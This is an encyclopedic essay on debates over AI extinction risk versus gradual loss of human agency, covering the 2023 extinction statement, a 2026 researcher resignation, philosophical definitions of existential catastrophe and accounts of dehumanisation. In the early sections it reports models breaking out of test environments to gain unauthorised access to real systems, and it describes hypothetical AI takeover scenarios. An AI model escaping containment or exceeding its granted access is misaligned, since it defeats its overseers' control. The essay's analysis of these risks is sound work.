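# Extinction, dehumanisation and the gradual loss of human agency as risks from AI

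## The dispute over which AI dangers matter most

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) fear different things. Some researchers think that a future AI system could kill every human being. Other writers expect people to survive but worry that they will rely on software for their judgement, be swayed by machine-made persuasion, have no work and have no real say in how their society runs. Both fears are older than the chatbots that made AI widely discussed. Two public episodes, in May 2023 and September 2026, shaped the current debate about them.

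### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

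The statement's signatories drew more notice than its wording. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, signed it. So did Bill Gates and the heads of three companies that were building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

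The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Signing it did not commit anyone to the view that other dangers matter less. In the press release the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks that people were already grappling with. The two camps also overlapped from the start, as the signatories include Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who have both since written about harms that build up gradually.

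The argument for taking extinction seriously relies mainly on two concepts. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering and strategy. People would struggle to stop such a system if it acted against them. Whether it would do so depends on *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until a system's outputs score well on examples and tests, but good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in situations the tests left out. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay from the months after the statement, gives an everyday example in which an AI system tasked with getting a table at a popular restaurant shuts down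 the phone networks so that nobody else can book.

### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Self-improving here means that AI systems build their own, more capable successors. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

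Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate against the pressure on the people doing it, who see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not call the work a sham, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that racing would force it to.

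Coxon's resignation might have been forgotten quickly if Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had not replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and that figure went into headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Fewer people heard his qualification, reported by Manx Radio, that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about systems nobody has built yet.

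Recent events made the warning easier to believe. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that models had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In one case an OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Hubinger's 10% estimate was not an outlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, set it beside a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". There is no record of past cases from which to calculate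 a rate, so the estimates are poor evidence of the true probability, though they are good evidence of what informed people believe.

The numbers also measure different things. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a personal estimate of the chance that AI brings about a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, distinguished loss of control from mass death. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expected that people who built superintelligence without better alignment would permanently lose control of it, and said that if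 this happened "most people could die". Even if no deaths followed, that loss of control would already be close to what the other camp fears.

### The replies

Within two weeks, several writers had replied that the real danger lay elsewhere, but few accused Coxon or Hubinger of lying. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products look powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon, however, had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held some in OpenAI. The science writer Philip Ball and Richard Seymour, writing from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), both accepted that the two men were speaking in good faith.

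The critics partly disputed whether extinction is likely at all. Seymour objects to the word "goals", arguing that a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. In his view, researchers describe its regular behaviour as if it had goals, which is harmless, but then reason as if those goals were real causes that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. This is a fair objection to stories of scheming machines, but a weaker one to the basic worry about alignment, because a faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. The remaining question is whether trained systems take harmful steps that nobody asked for, which experiments and incidents can help to answer.

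The summer's break-outs are such evidence, though they can be read in two ways. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, relays the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account that, in the OpenAI case, the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off and engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. She sees the lesson as one about OpenAI's security. The model did something its makers had not sanctioned, and it could do so because people had been careless. Neither fact does much to show that AI could kill eight billion people. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the AI industry, says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from motive and intellect to killing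 every human.

The critics disagreed about what deserves attention instead. Ball listed fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse images, breach of copyright and the use of deepfakes to subvert democracy. He also reported the charge that talk of extinction provides a smokescreen for such things. In a later essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he turned to the industry's power to set the terms of the debate. Marcus feared the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued that the neglected risk was economic or social destabilisation as AI changes how people work and communicate. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects any AI capable of ending humanity to be intelligent enough to value it, and worries more about people who use AI to oppress and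 kill other people.

Several of these dangers are fast. A fraudster can empty a bank account in an afternoon, and an AI-guided weapon kills at once. The longer-running dispute is about a narrower group, given the neutral label *slow harms* here: manipulation, the weakening of people's judgement, the loss of jobs, and the loss of influence over one's own life or one's society. The damage builds up through many small steps, most of which look harmless or even welcome when people take them. The shared label leaves open whether these harms have anything important in common.

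The clearest early statement of the worry is the *Scientific American* essay with the restaurant booking in it. Its writer, from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, thought the booking scenario was science fiction and described AI as confined to narrow tasks and far from able to plan. That description is now out of date, since models broke out of their test environments three years later. The rest of the argument does not depend on AI being weak. The writer argues that people are creatures who make judgements, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and that they get less practice and become worse at judging as they hand these decisions over to algorithms. "The human species will survive such losses," the writer concedes, but human life will be poorer. More capable AI makes this more pressing because people can hand over more of their judgements to it.

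Many people seem to hold both fears. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated 9 September 2026, with roughly 2,300 responses. In it, 64% said advanced AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger the survival of the human race one day, and 80% expected heavy job losses in the next five to ten years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% must have expected both. The figures warrant some caution because the firm is aligned with the Democratic Party and a think tank has criticised its AI polling for leading questions.

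### Two futures and three claims

Two invented futures make it easier to see what the parties disagree about.

In the *empty future*, a company switches on a system that has done well in tests and does research better than any of its staff. Over the following year the system gains access to laboratories, money and power stations, and begins to act towards a goal that nobody chose. One spring it releases a disease, and by autumn everyone is dead.

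In the *comfortable future*, everyone has a warm house, good food and excellent machine doctors. AI systems run the companies, draft the laws and choose what each person reads. Elections still take place, but whoever wins follows the systems' advice, because the last few governments that ignored it did badly. A woman who objects to the building plan for her town receives a kind, well-reasoned answer that half persuades her, and work begins on schedule. People have lost power without anyone seizing it, and too gradually for anyone to name the day it happened.

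Critics of the focus on extinction often conclude, simply because a comfortable but dehumanised future would be terrible, that it is a separate danger equal to extinction. That conclusion contains three claims, and each needs its own argument.

One position is *equal importance*, the view that slow harms matter as much as extinction. This can be a claim about how bad the outcomes are or about how much attention they deserve now. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives extinction a 10% chance and a comfortable future with little human agency a 40% chance. If concern should follow probability multiplied by badness, that person should be equally concerned about both when the comfortable future is a quarter as bad as extinction. So a person can think extinction is much worse and still give slow harms equal attention. It is harder to argue that the two are equally *bad*, because people in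 the comfortable future are alive, can have grandchildren, and might still change their minds about the machines.

The two dangers also seem to differ in kind, since one future has people in it and the other has none. That difference is less clear if the people in the comfortable future can never regain control of their decisions. Humanity would then have permanently lost the power to shape its future, and some philosophers would class that loss with extinction as the same sort of catastrophe. The two dangers might even converge. Proponents of "gradual disempowerment", which CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought to a wide audience in October 2026, think that a step-by-step loss of influence could itself end in disaster for humanity. Even if the dangers do differ in kind, that would not show that they matter equally or which is worse.

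The last claim, *membership of one category*, is that manipulation, weakened judgement, joblessness and political powerlessness are forms of a single danger. They occur together in the comfortable future only because the story was written that way. A translator who loses her living to AI may reason as clearly as before, while a highly paid lawyer may keep his job but let a chatbot make every decision at work and in his marriage. Regular payments to everyone would replace the translator's income but do nothing for the lawyer, and a ban on manipulative chatbots would not restore her wages. If the harms form one category, they must share something despite these differences, such as a common cause or a loss that each inflicts in a different way.

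## Human extinction and existential catastrophe

In everyday use, an "existential risk" is a risk that everyone dies. For more than twenty years, philosophers who study such risks have defined the term more broadly, to cover some futures in which billions of people are still alive. Whether their definitions cover a comfortable future depends on easily missed details of the wording, such as whose potential has to survive and who counts as human.

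### Bostrom's bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified dangers by scope and intensity. Their scope can be personal, local or global. Their intensity is *endurable* if people can recover or find ways to cope, and *terminal* if the danger kills them or irreversibly cripples their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Terminal dangers therefore include life imprisonment as well as death for one person, and permanent enslavement as well as genocide for a people. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal.

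The idea of existential catastrophe therefore included permanent loss of freedom from the beginning. Bostrom puts life imprisonment in the same class as death, even if the prisoner is healthy and well fed.

Bostrom formally defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Earth-originating intelligent life" describes human beings today, but it also covers minds that people might build or become. The potential Bostrom has in mind is largely the potential to become *posthuman*, which means having far greater capacities than people have now.

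He then names four ways to lose that potential. A *bang* is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which intelligent life dies out. The cause might be nuclear war, an engineered virus or a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who posed it in the process. In a *crunch*, human life carries on but can never develop into anything posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal and oil it would need to rebuild, or a world government might hold power permanently through surveillance or mind control. Bostrom's example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where conditioning and drugs keep the citizens content.

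In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. That could happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals to suit themselves. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have completely or almost completely disappeared.

The whimper is closest to the fear of slow harms. Bostrom sketches how one might happen in what he calls a suggestive narrative and not a proof. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, while a human generation takes about fifteen years, so natural selection would run far faster among them. It would favour whatever is productive. People value many things that may not be productive, and a mind that spent resources on such "hobbies" would lose ground to one that put everything into growth. The winners might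 not be conscious. If property rights held perfectly, the hobbyists could keep what they owned while their share of the total shrank. Otherwise their competitors could drive them to extinction. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that did not, so the protection works only if every society adopts it.

The scenario involves no conflict or malicious actor, and Bostrom thought the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun. His definition therefore covers more than decisive risk, which arises from a single overwhelming event. He judged crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability and wanted long-term planners to worry about the evolutionary whimper. Overall, he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four classes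 and every cause, so it is not a forecast of human deaths.

The definition also covers futures that many people would not mind. Bostrom accepts that a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, a "crunch" he calls technological arrest. If humanity settled permanently into self-governing farming villages, with healthy children and lively town meetings, his definition would count this as a catastrophe, even though the villagers might have more say over their lives than most people do today. Someone who fears dehumanisation might welcome such a future. Bostrom's definition is based on lost potential, so a loss of human agency counts only when it also reduces humanity's potential.

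### Ord's unrecoverable dystopia

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three kinds: extinction; *unrecoverable collapse*, in which civilisation is permanently lost; and *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

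The comfortable future does not clearly fit that description. If its people can never take back control, it is unrecoverable, but it is hard to call it terrible when they live so well. People who think happiness is most of what makes a life good will deny that it is a dystopia, while those who think a good life has to be partly of one's own making can reasonably call it one. Ord's wording does not settle the disagreement, because it is about what has value. The comfortable future might still count as an existential catastrophe under his general definition, since even a pleasant world might fall far short of what humanity could have achieved.

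How strictly we read "unrecoverable" also matters. Few people in the comfortable future would want to revolt, but a later generation might, and it might succeed. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* quotes a helpful definition from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's *expected* value. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a future in which people govern themselves is worth 100, the comfortable future is worth 10, and people who have lost control have a 1% chance of regaining it. The expected value is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10, or 10.9. If humanity had been certain of the better future beforehand, it has lost about 89% of its expected value even though it could still regain control.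 On a natural reading of Greaves, a loss of control that is very hard but not impossible to reverse could therefore be an existential catastrophe.

Sauchelli also reports a definition that explicitly includes loss of agency. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "existential risk" for the risk that humanity does not survive, and they count "extinction, near-extinction, and loss of autonomy" as ways of not surviving. The comfortable future clearly qualifies under this definition, but only because they stipulate that people who are alive and well can count as not having survived. A sceptic can decline to use the word that way.

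### Which beings have to survive

Bostrom and Ord both write about a potential that someone must exist to fulfil, though not necessarily members of our species. Ord writes that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. The philosopher Émile Torres has developed terms for the differences this makes. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres mentions at least six types of human extinction and defines three.

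*Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out permanently. *Final extinction* happens if the species dies out and leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres asks the reader to picture a world exactly like ours, with the same concerts and full bars, in which nobody feels anything. Many people would say that such a world contains nothing of value.

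These terms classify the empty future differently from ordinary speech. The AI system that released the disease is still running after the last person dies, so humanity has a successor of a kind. Torres classes a similar case, in which a superintelligence kills everyone to make paperclips, as terminal and normative extinction but not final extinction. The same event is somewhat hard to place in Bostrom's scheme. He lists badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct, but the machine is itself intelligent and came from Earth. Read literally, his definition of existential risk covers the case only through its second half, on curtailed potential, though he also lists flawed superintelligence among the shrieks.

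Torres concludes from the vocabulary that many prominent people who warn about AI and extinction would not mind losing *Homo sapiens* if the right successors took over. Some writers do hold such views. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. But this is little evidence of what the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement believe, and Torres grants that not all of them share the outlook. Hubinger's warning that AI "could kill all humans" clearly refers to the species. Torres's point about language is stronger than the accusation. Torres (2025) observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve our species and the other would welcome its replacement.

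Torres defines normative extinction in terms of what comes after us. Despite its name, it therefore apparently excludes the comfortable future, in which the species survives but something essential has gone. Mantella (2026), discussing Torres's work in *La dictadura del futuro*, separates the end of a species from the end of the properties that make humanity matter, and thinks either could happen without the other. His example is the film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* is still alive but "humanity" is lost. On Mantella's reading, a living population can undergo normative extinction.

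In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses hypothetical cases to test what the word means, and reaches a conclusion close to Mantella's. In one case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, or people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. In a third, everyone leads a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in every case, but she expects most readers to feel that humanity has not. She therefore defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing".

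The contested part of her argument is her insistence on bodies, because if people value reason, culture and flourishing, machines that had all of them should do just as well. Finneron-Burns replies with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who writes symphonies, but it can matter *to us* that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli is unpersuaded and asks why kinship should carry such weight in practical choices. That is a fair question, though people seldom give such reasons for caring more about their own children than about a stranger's.

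### What kind of thing a person is

Sauchelli starts with the more basic question of what we are, which philosophers call a question of *personal ontology*. If an existential risk is a risk to *us*, then what counts as our extinction depends on what we are. He compares two kinds of answer.

*Animalism* is the view that each of us is a human organism, which persists as long as enough of its internal organisation continues, whatever happens to its mind. The *psychological approach* is the view that each of us is a mind or self, which lasts only as long as enough of its mental life continues. When machines keep a body alive after all memory and experience have gone, the animalist thinks the person is still there, while the psychological theorist thinks the person has ceased to exist. Many people find the psychological view more plausible when they consider brain transplants. If surgeons moved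 your brain into another body and your mind went with it, you would probably think that you had changed bodies rather than that a stranger had acquired your memories.

Each view has problems when applied to a whole species. Suppose environmental damage causes our descendants to evolve into a new species, but they still speak some of our languages and enjoy our books. A strict animalist, who thinks being *Homo sapiens* is essential to us, has to call this our extinction. Sauchelli suspects that many people who study existential risk would not. The animalist can loosen the view to accept any biological organism with the right ancestry and way of life. But suppose the environment gets so bad that people gradually replace their bodies with artificial parts, until only the upper brain or the nervous system is left. Even the looser view counts this as extinction, although the procedure is completely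 successful and the patients go home to their families and resume their conversations.

The psychological approach avoids that result but could count some machines among us. On *functionalism*, a theory on which a mental state depends on what it does and not on what it is made of, an AI system with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity could be one of us. Humanity might then not be extinct even if such systems were the only ones left on Earth. Other theories hold that consciousness needs living tissue, in which case humanity would be extinct. Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least of the current kind, can be some of us, because he is not convinced that the relevant kind of consciousness is possible without biology.

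The choice of theory also affects whether slow harms can count as extinction. For an animalist, no amount of weakened judgement can amount to extinction, because the organism lives on. On the psychological approach, Sauchelli points out, something that broke the continuity of everyone's memories could count as an existential risk even if every human organism survived. Some versions hold that a self needs a particular structure of will or moral agency, so a deep enough loss of that structure would end the person. The people in the comfortable future have not lost that much. The woman who objects to the building plan still remembers, reasons and forms intentions. She has no effect on the outcome, but neither theory makes that a condition of her existence, so she and her neighbours have not gone extinct. Calling her future an existential catastrophe therefore requires an argument about lost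 potential or lost value.

### Four futures compared

Applying the definitions to the same events shows most clearly how they differ. In one future, every human dies and no machine or other successor remains. In another, machines keep a few thousand people alive, as a zoo keeps rare animals. In a third, billions live comfortably but can change nothing. In the last, conscious digital beings gradually replace humanity and build a thriving civilisation. Each outcome in the table is assumed to be permanent.

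| Outcome | Bostrom: existential catastrophe? | Ord: existential catastrophe? | Torres: which extinction? | Finneron-Burns: has humanity ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans die | Yes, a bang | Yes, extinction | Terminal and final | Yes |
| A few thousand kept alive | Probably, a crunch or shriek | Probably, a collapse or dystopia | Not terminal or final | Probably |
| Billions live well, powerless | Only if potential is lost | Only if potential is lost | Not terminal or final | Only if reason or flourishing is lost |
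| Digital successors | No, if they fulfil the potential | No, if they are moral agents with a good future | Terminal only | Yes |

The writers all agree only on the first row. In the second, some answers are "probably" because it is unclear whether the machines are conscious. If they are mindless, nearly everything of value has been lost. If they are conscious and living very well, their future might fulfil the potential that Bostrom's definition is concerned with, and the fate of the people in the enclosure would barely affect the answer. The writers disagree on the last row because they disagree about whether the species itself matters. An animalist would side with Finneron-Burns, while a functionalist might say that nobody has been replaced.

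The third row matters most for the dispute over slow harms, and its classification depends on whether human progress continues after humans lose control. If progress stops too, the comfortable future is a crunch much like *Brave New World*. If the AI systems go on to cure ageing, settle other planets and help people become posthuman in ways that people would have endorsed, then by Bostrom's measure little potential may have been lost, even though humans had no say. Critics who value self-government for its own sake will find this unsatisfactory, with good reason. A definition based on potential treats human control mainly as a means of reaching a good future, so losing that control does not count as a catastrophe if AI systems bring about such a future instead.

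A loss of human agency counts as an existential catastrophe under the established definitions when it is global, permanent and severe enough to destroy most of humanity's potential or value. This includes a permanent tyranny, and can include a society that gradually gave up control without a tyrant. Only definitions like the one in *AI Survival Stories* include the loss of autonomy in itself.

Temporary losses are not existential catastrophes, however terrible they are. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which he calls endurable because humanity could eventually recover. If one generation left its decisions to chatbots and the next took them back, that loss would also be endurable. Partial losses do not count either. If AI left the citizens of one country powerless for ever, the harm would be terminal for them but local, like the enslavement of a people.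 If it left everyone somewhat worse at judging and somewhat less able to influence their government, the harm would be global but probably not drastic. Individual harms, such as a translator losing her living or a lawyer letting a chatbot run his marriage, are far too small to count.

It is often impossible to tell at the time whether a loss is an existential catastrophe, because that depends on whether it turns out to be permanent. Someone living under the first government to follow its AI advisers in everything could not know whether the arrangement would last ten years or ten thousand. Harms that are not existential can still be important. Bostrom writes that to call a risk endurable "is evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious".

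## What dehumanisation means

By the established definitions, a loss of human control is an existential catastrophe only when it destroys most of humanity's potential or value. Many critics of AI object to something else, which they call *dehumanisation*. The word can mean using people as tools, seeing them as less than human, or losing abilities that matter in a human life. Some writers apply it to humanity as a whole, to describe a future in which the species survives but nobody lives a genuinely human life. A person can suffer one of these harms without the others, and reducing one can make another worse.

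### Using people as tools

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), the pope's first encyclical, or major teaching letter, is about AI. It marks 135 years since *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII confronted the industrial capitalism of his day. Leo XIV writes that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity and has greatly improved how people live. He worries about who controls it, since private companies now drive most development and some can do more than many governments.

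Leo bases his argument on two construction projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with a single language and a single technology build a tower to make a name for themselves, and he thinks this shows the limits of any effort that sacrifices "human dignity for efficiency". Rebuilding the ruined wall of Jerusalem also takes organisation and hard labour, but Nehemiah gives each family a section to rebuild and listens to their concerns.

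The encyclical's fourth chapter deals with truth, work and freedom, three areas in which a powerful organisation might use people. A platform can mislead its readers to hold their attention, an employer can treat staff as a cost to cut, and a company can profit from an app that its users cannot stop using. In a message to a United Nations summit in July 2026, which Mercy World (2026) reproduced, Leo also named "the loss of human agency in critical areas" among the things that prompted the encyclical.

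The underlying idea does not depend on religion. Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A man who hires a plumber uses her as a means to a working tap, but he also treats her as an end if he deals with her honestly and leaves her free to refuse the job. If he lies about what the job involves, she cannot agree to what he is really doing, and he is using her merely as a means. Kant also wrote that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and therefore no equivalent.

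Leo spoke in similar terms on 25 September 2026 at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. He warned that human ideas and relations "risk being impoverished by a process of dehumanization" (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*). He found it paradoxical that we call computers intelligent while judging people by their efficiency and discarding those who no longer seem productive.

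Kant bases human dignity on the capacity to reason and to set one's own moral law, which raises awkward questions about infants and people with advanced dementia. Pope Leo instead bases it on being made in the image of God, so no loss of ability can reduce it. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told his audience that a person's worth does not depend on what they can do. That view is hard to reconcile with describing a loss of abilities as dehumanising.

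### Seeing people as less than human

Psychologists usually use "dehumanisation" to mean a way of perceiving others. This is different from using people as tools, which someone can do while knowing that they are people. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand his victim's loneliness to exploit it.

The psychologist Nick Haslam gave the standard account in *Dehumanization* (2006). He distinguishes two forms, each based on a different idea of what being human involves. *Animalistic* dehumanisation denies people the qualities that separate us from animals, such as civility, moral sensibility and rational self-control. People who do this see others as coarse, childlike or driven by instinct. It tends to come with contempt or disgust and is common in ethnic hatred, where one group calls another vermin or apes. *Mechanistic* dehumanisation denies people the qualities that are typical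 of human beings and separate us from machines, including emotional warmth, openness, individuality and depth. People who do this see others as cold, passive and interchangeable. Haslam connects this form with technology and medicine, and it tends to come with indifference.

Most worries about AI concern the mechanistic form. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor (2024) says she thinks the way people talk about AI encourages this form. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio why he kept calling AI "superhuman". She agreed that putting unreliable systems into infrastructure and defence is dangerous, but objected to the word because a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence does not become more than human by solving problems faster. She fears that if people accept that it does, they will come to see themselves as slower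 problem-solvers and value human agency less.

Experiments can test something close to that psychological claim. In *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2025), Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill report five studies of how people respond to AI agents that seem to have social and emotional abilities. People attributed something like a human mind to these agents. They then saw actual people as less human, and became more willing to support or engage in mistreating them. Kim and McGill explain this as *assimilation*, in which our judgements of two things move closer together when they seem to belong to the same category. Seeing AI agents as more human can therefore lead us to see people as less human.

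The result gives Vallor's argument some indirect support. The agents lowered people's view of humanity by seeming emotional, whereas she objects to calling machines superhuman for their ability to calculate. Many people call chess programs superhuman without thinking less of the people they know. The studies also measured reactions to brief encounters, so they cannot show whether years of talking to a chatbot would change how someone treats colleagues.

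By contrast, Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray found in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020) that thinking about robot workers reduced people's prejudice against other human groups, apparently by drawing attention to what all humans share. Both findings could be right. We may see people as more machine-like when machines seem human, but notice what people have in common when machines seem alien. If so, AI's effect on how we see one another depends partly on design choices, such as whether a company gives its assistant a warm voice and apparent feelings.

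### Losing human abilities

People can also lose abilities and experiences they regard as essential to being human without anyone using or despising them. The Scientific American essay on the decline of judgement, by the philosopher Nir Eisikovits, calls AI an existential risk "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense" because it can cause this kind of loss. Besides the decline of judgement, he describes how recommendation systems replace chance discoveries with prediction, so people less often stumble on a place or an activity that changes their lives. He adds that chatbots may end the student essay, one of the main ways that teachers train people to think critically.

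The example of chance is the weaker of the two, because recommendation systems also introduce people to music they would never have found, and people who want to discover things by chance can still browse in a bookshop. The student essay matters more because someone who never learned to work through an argument will find it harder to notice when a machine has given them a bad one.

Vallor developed a similar worry about morality in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She draws on Aristotle's idea of *practical wisdom*, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. People acquire it by acting in hard situations and learning from what happens, not by learning rules. A daughter who nurses her father through a long illness may become more patient and perceptive, but she misses that practice if a robot does the nursing. Vallor thinks technology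 can also help people develop moral skills, which is the "upskilling" in her title. For example, a robot that does the lifting might leave an exhausted daughter with the energy to listen.

Experiments can measure how far AI weakens skills, but deciding which losses count as dehumanising is a philosophical problem. Few people can now shoe a horse or recite an epic poem from memory, and hardly anyone thinks this has made people less human. Judgement seems different because we use it to decide which other abilities to give up. People who lose the habit of judging for themselves may be unable to tell that anything needs reconsidering, whereas they could still reconsider a decision to stop doing mental arithmetic.

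### Survival without a genuinely human life

The philosopher Hans Jonas extended the idea from single lives to the whole future. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and near consequences, while modern technology can affect everyone who will ever live. He therefore proposed that we should act so that the effects of our action are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". This rule forbids gambling with humanity's existence and, because of the word "genuine", with what makes that existence human.

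Jonas based both of these demands on human responsibility. He thought humanity ought to continue because human beings are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, and a world without them would contain no responsibility. If that is why our survival matters, surviving without the ability to take responsibility for anything would defeat its purpose. Jonas expected that people in such a future might be content, but he did not think this would excuse us. He regarded their failure to protest as the most serious charge against whoever had made them that way.

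Jonas gives critics of the comfortable future an argument that definitions based on potential cannot. AI systems might cure ageing and settle other planets, but he would still object if nobody was left who could take responsibility for how things went. The people in that future have not quite reached this point, since they still vote, and the woman who objects to the building plan is trying to take responsibility for her town. But Jonas would worry that her grandchildren may never think of objecting.

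Leo XIV (2026) cited a related idea at UNESCO. According to the official text in *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, he recalled John Paul II telling the same organisation in 1980 that people live a truly human life thanks to culture. Both popes and Jonas hold that a human life requires more than being alive. Jonas stresses responsibility, while John Paul II stressed culture, and a future might keep one without the other. For example, people in the comfortable future might still sing in choirs and paint, but have no responsibility.

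### A picker, a patient and a columnist

Three invented cases show where these ideas conflict.

A woman picks orders in a warehouse where software sets her hourly target, records her pauses and warns her when she falls behind. One week she is slow because her son is ill, and she has no way to tell anyone who could take it into account. Kant and Leo would both say that the company is using her as a tool, because her own reasons have no bearing on how it treats her. Haslam's account fits less well because it concerns how people are perceived, and the software has no opinion of her, while her manager may think of her warmly. Treatment and perception should therefore be kept apart, since a company can treat people as interchangeable parts even though nobody in it sees them that way. Loss of abilities is hardly an issue here, because the job needed little judgement before the software was introduced.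 For Jonas, a single warehouse is too small to matter, but it would matter a great deal if the whole world were run this way.

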